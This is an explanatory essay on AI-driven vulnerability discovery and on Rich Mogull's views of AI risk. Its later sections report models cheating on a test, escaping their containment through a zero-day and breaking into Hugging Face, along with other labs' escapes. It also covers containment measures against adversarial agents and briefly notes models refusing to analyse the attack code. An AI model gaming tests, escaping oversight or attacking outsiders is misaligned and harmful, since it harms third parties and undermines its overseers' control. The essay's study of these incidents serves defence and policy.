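Microsoft's patch counts rose after the briefing. It fixed more than 630 flaws in July and nearly 1,000 in September, both records at the time (The Stack, 2026). In October it fixed over 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Another 1,093 in November took the year's total past 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft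 attributes the increase to AI.

Only one of October's flaws and one of November's were known to be under attack when Microsoft released the patches. Garrity (2026) found the same pattern more widely in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's study of the first half of the year. The number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could trace to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

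In November VulnCheck still put the share of flaws that attackers had exploited at around 1.4%, but the total number of flaws had grown sharply. If that share holds for all 100,000 flaws, attackers have exploited about 1,400 of them, a much faster pace than in the first half of the year. Evidence of attacks tends to surface months after a flaw is published, so the count for 2026 will keep rising.

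The briefing's figures for speed have held up less well. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Attackers are getting faster, but a company still has weeks rather than hours to respond to the typical exploited flaw. The Zero Day Clock's average may be so much lower partly because recent flaws that will take a long time to be exploited aren't counted yet, and they would raise the average.

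In 23% of Garrity's cases (the figure for 2025 was 29%), attackers struck on or before the day the flaw was published, so even the fastest team could not have patched in time. These cases are the best argument for segmentation and the other basics. For other flaws, the data support giving priority to those with evidence of attack, as the insurer did with its gateway. A US government directive now takes this approach, with deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws.

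The briefing's main concern was customers who are slow to install patches, but Glasswing seems to have run into a delay at an earlier stage. Few of the flaws Anthropic found had reached the public catalogue. In May the company reported 23,019 findings. By the time of Garrity's study, 126 had led to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one. Anthropic's public ledger still had only the 1,611 entries it opened with, and more than 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline. Some makers may have fixed flaws without publishing them, but a backlog is likely. Volunteers who maintain libraries in their spare time can't match Microsoft, which can turn AI's discoveries into a thousand patches a month.

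### Was the warning overhyped?

Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-found flaws has been "real but modest" and that giving defenders advanced models has probably helped them more than it has helped attackers. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers exploit, so it benefits when customers believe that most flaws can wait. But its figures are more specific than anything in the briefing.

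Other reviewers accepted that the threat was real and discussed the advice. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, called the paper one of the more comprehensive guides for practitioners. SecurityWeek's *‘Mythos-Ready’ Security* described it as a good place to start but noted that the basics were not new and that the first draft did not mention backups. This is a serious omission, since some attackers destroy data and patching cannot restore it. The May version includes advice for boards to measure how quickly the company recovers, but backups are still not among the 11 actions. The security consultancy TrustedSec, writing about the wider reaction to Mythos, argued that when attacks become cheaper, the long-term answer usually comes from the whole software industry adapting until the old attacks are unprofitable, not from trying to "patch a little harder".

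At the launch, Evron had defended the haste, saying the team published "because CISOs needed it now, not when it was perfect". Mogull was more measured in his introduction to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026), published in July, where he called AI deeply disruptive and in some respects overhyped. He expected it to favour attackers for now and probably defenders in the end, a view consistent with both Garrity's argument and TrustedSec's.

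That paper summarises three meetings at which hundreds of security leaders discussed the problem. They reported that the main difficulty was now deciding which flaws were real and important, and then fixing them, rather than finding them. This complicates the briefing's first action, because a company that points AI at its own code will get a longer list of flaws to fix unless it first confirms which ones an attacker could use. The participants also disputed that such work required a model as strong as Mythos, saying that older models could do it with well-designed software around them. These are the impressions of people who chose to attend, but the slow progress of Glasswing's findings fits their account of the main difficulty.

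Garrity's figures measure how long attackers take to start using a published flaw, but not how fast they move once inside. In February 2026 the security company Sysdig documented an AI-based attack that gained administrator access in eight minutes, according to the SANS Institute. This single case, from before Mythos, can't show how common such attacks are.

It does support the briefing's warning about slow detection and response. Companies designed their alerts and approvals with human attackers in mind, and an attack this fast could take over a system before anyone reads the first alert. The briefing recommends traps and automated responses partly because they can act at machine speed, but its timetable gives companies up to 90 days to start on either, which looks too slow if such attacks become common.

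## How does Mogull describe the risks of AI in his own writing?

In the April briefing, Mogull and his co-authors worried mostly about people who use AI to attack. In *Downwind of the Labs*, published on the CSA's blog on 17 August, Mogull (2026) wrote about attacks that nobody had ordered. AI models under evaluation had escaped their test environments that summer and reached outside systems, and he compared these escapes to industrial accidents that harm the neighbours. The essay is the closest he has come to writing about AI safety in Lin and colleagues' sense, which concerns unintended harm.

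### The July 2026 test escapes

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its live systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. According to Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had lowered their safeguards to test their hacking skills. The models were trying to cheat on the test and got out through a zero-day vulnerability. The intrusion lasted four days.

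Hugging Face then struggled to investigate. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on the models that attacked, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that the leading Western models' safeguards made them refuse to analyse the attack code, so the response team had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached another company's systems because an outside testing firm had misconfigured something.

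The CSA discussed the Hugging Face attack with nearly 700 security chiefs on 23 July and released a post-mortem four days later. Mogull is listed first among the post-mortem's ten authors, but its credits, like those of the April briefing, don't show who wrote what. *Downwind of the Labs* followed three weeks later under his name alone.

### Why an industrial accident?

Mogull starts with a rule from hazardous materials response, where crews park uphill and upwind and work out where the plume is going before they treat anyone. Most industrial accidents stay on the site, but some send a plume over the town.

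He argues that society regulates chemical plants because of that possibility. Insurance can cover the plant's own losses, but the people in the town never signed a contract with it. He compares this with two familiar kinds of computer failure. When a large Amazon or Microsoft data-centre region goes down, much of the internet fails too, but the customers chose that provider and accepted terms that cover downtime. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update took down about 8.5 million machines and grounded airlines, did far more damage, but everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no agreement with OpenAI about the risks of its tests.

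As far as Mogull can tell, these are the first significant cases in which a company's computing accident directly hit an organisation that had no relationship with it. The word "directly" is important, because the stranded airline passengers had not chosen CrowdStrike either. A similar accident also happened in 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student, released an experimental program that spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of strangers' computers. Morris was not a company, so Mogull's claim is still correct as worded, but the problem is older than he suggests.

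Mogull expects AI to follow the same course as chemicals, aviation and nuclear power. Either the industry controls itself, or governments eventually do it with "a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver". He predicts that regulation will become more likely if the escapes continue and the labs can't show that they are in control. He doesn't propose a law or explain what a lab would have to show. He works for an organisation that runs voluntary assessments and stands to gain if labs choose to control themselves.

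### Every company's small chemical plant

Mogull finds it more interesting that the problem will spread beyond the labs. He compares giving an AI agent passwords, tools and network access to a company building its own small chemical plant. He asks what would stop a company's AI penetration tester, an agent that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, from going on to attack a trusted partner.

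He recommends four precautions. Suppose the tester finds a password for a supplier's ordering system and tries to use it:

- **Isolation** that assumes the agent is hostile would block the connection, because the supplier isn't on the list of permitted targets.
- **Independent monitoring** would record the attempt even if the agent's own log left it out.
- **A kill switch** would cut off the agent's network access and passwords, without relying on the agent to obey an order to stop.
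- **An incident plan** that extends beyond the company would say who has to call the supplier.

His other example, a sales agent that deletes a supplier's data, is harder to prevent because the agent needs access to that data to do its job. The company has to limit what the agent may do with the data, for example by letting it read and add records but not delete them. In *Core Collapse*, a February 2026 post, Mogull had recommended permissions tied to each task.

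Gadi Evron, who co-edited the post-mortem, drew a different lesson from the same attack. In the Cloud Security Alliance press release, he called for controls inside agents that watch their actions and decisions, "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing". Evron's company sells protection for AI agents, but the attack supports his doubt about sandboxing, since OpenAI's models did get out of a sandbox. Mogull's precautions are still a better place to start because they don't depend on the agent reporting honestly. A company can use both, and the post-mortem's checklist includes full records of what agents do as well as blocked outgoing connections and an independent shutdown.

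### Bad engineering or a warning?

Klonick, a law professor writing in Lawfare, blames OpenAI. She says the company switched off safeguards, misconfigured its containment and then described the result as evidence of how capable its models were. She argues that OpenAI turned an apology into an advertisement shortly before a planned share offering, though she doesn't accuse it of staging the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) supports part of her account, reporting that OpenAI used its disclosure to argue that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

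Many security specialists also saw a failure of engineering. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". After OpenAI published its post-mortem in August, Jake Williams went further in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). He said OpenAI was negligent in failing to detect the attack after it had already identified one piece of software as a main target for its agents. Mogull wrote before that report appeared, and he does not judge whether OpenAI was at fault.

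*Four AI Escapes*, a note issued under the AI Safety Initiative's name, treats the incidents as an industry-wide failure of governance. It is one of the AI-assisted notes, so it does not establish the CSA's position. Mogull is mainly concerned with who gets hurt, rather than with the note's subject of who should have been in control. Like the note, he treats the escapes as one pattern, writing that they had the "same shape" despite their different details.

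ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* disputes Mogull's grouping. It covers cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and finds separate failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and test integrity. The distinction matters for prevention, because a lab whose contractor misconfigured a test needs to supervise its contractors, but that would have done nothing about OpenAI's zero-day. Mogull's grouping still works well enough for an organisation affected by such an incident.

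Others thought the models' behaviour was the real warning. Klonick cites Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risks from AI, who said the breach showed the threat from superintelligent systems and called again for an international ban on developing them. One breach by models with lowered safeguards is weak evidence for a ban. But Klonick's explanation that "someone left the door open" only covers how the models escaped, not why they then broke into another company for the sake of a test when nobody had told them to. She allows that safety researchers, who had warned of this kind of attack for years, can plausibly claim vindication.

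### A chemical leak doesn't look for a way out

Mogull's accident comparison is most useful for deciding what outsiders are owed. A town needs alarms, inspections and compensation whether a leak came from bad luck or bad management. Klonick tells the story very differently from Mogull, but her proposals would provide much the same for AI: compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal tests. She points out that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover what labs do with models internally, which is where this breach began.

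The comparison to a chemical leak works less well for containment, because a leak has no goal. A sound tank holds gas, and escaped gas goes where the wind takes it, but OpenAI's models used a large amount of computing to find a way out of their containment. They also didn't reach Hugging Face by chance. They broke in while trying to cheat on their test, and Mogull himself calls the victims targets. A company therefore can't protect itself from this kind of attack by keeping its distance, as it could with a leak.

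Unlike chlorine, AI models can also get better at escaping from one year to the next. Engineers can test a tank at a higher pressure than it will ever have to hold, but a lab can't test its containment against a model more capable than any it has. A good safety record with today's models is therefore weak evidence about the next ones. Mogull partly makes up for this by advising companies to assume that the agent is adversarial.

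### The same approach since 2024

Mogull was already thinking this way in July 2024, when he explained Apple's private cloud for AI requests in *How Apple Intelligence Sets a New Bar for AI Security* for TidBITS, an Apple news site. In *On TidBITS* (2024), a post about the article on his own blog, he admired Apple for assuming that a skilled attacker would get physical access to its servers. Apple had limited the damage in advance by ensuring that even an attacker who took over a server could not steer a chosen person's requests to it.

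In *Core Collapse*, he turned this into a general argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders. AI is very good at searches with clear limits, and an attacker only has to find one route to one objective, while a defender has to protect everything from every possible attack, indefinitely.

Mogull recommends adding boundaries because each one makes the attacker's search harder. If an attack had an even chance of crossing each of five independent boundaries, it would cross all five about once in 32 attempts. Real boundaries are rarely independent, and an AI agent can make 32 attempts quickly. Mogull therefore also recommends traps that raise an alarm, so that failed attempts risk exposing the attacker.

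Mogull thinks companies are adding to the danger by adopting AI. Older systems accept commands in a fixed format, so a security team can write rules about what to allow. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so no set of rules can catch every prompt injection. A successful injection can make the agent do anything it has permission to do. He proposes putting fixed limits around the agent, since nobody can predict everything it might read.

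He makes a similar point about human approval. In Snyder's podcast *Rich Mogull of Cloud Security Alliance*, he analyses an outage involving Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. Too much automation and too many privileges can let software tear down a company's systems while the person who is supposed to check it is away. In July 2026 he and Chris Farris began a series on "security invariants" for AI, which are rules that apply to everyone, including founders. *AI Invariants Part 1* (2026) came out on 30 July, and by October they had started writing the invariants.

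Fixed limits take skill to build, and many schools, small hospitals and local credit unions have hardly any security staff. In *Core Collapse*, Mogull advised such organisations to move their applications to large hosting companies that can defend them. He acknowledged that this concentrates risk. It would also increase the damage from failures like the CrowdStrike outage, in which one supplier's mistake affects thousands of customers.

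These precautions are all meant to contain an agent that might misbehave. Mogull appears to have published nothing under his own name on alignment (building AI systems that reliably do what people intend) or on long-term dangers such as people losing control of AI altogether. His precautions don't require knowing why an agent misbehaves, but they work only if the limits on it hold. He has not addressed what happens if a future model can get through all of them.

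### What he expects from governments

Mogull's view of regulation has shifted but not reversed. In a February remark about large hosting companies, not AI labs, he relied on insurers and market pressure to manage the risk because he didn't expect regulation to change any time soon.

He discussed the labs in April, in Techstrong TV's *The Cyber Core Collapse* (2026). The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the one who says he has been at the CSA full time since October is evidently Mogull. He supported leaving Project Glasswing to Anthropic and its industry partners because governance bodies take years to build, and he doubted that the companies would hand control to an organisation like the CSA. He thought governments would have a role later, mostly because of "social collapse" and lost jobs. *Downwind of the Labs*, by contrast, says the labs' own accidents could lead to regulation.

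In June, according to Klonick, the Trump administration had already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Mogull mentions neither the export controls nor the bill. Klonick objects that a mandatory kill switch addresses the problem of machines that are too powerful, and would not have fixed OpenAI's test environment. The bill's reporting requirement is closer to what she wants, and it would help people affected by an incident learn sooner which company it came from.
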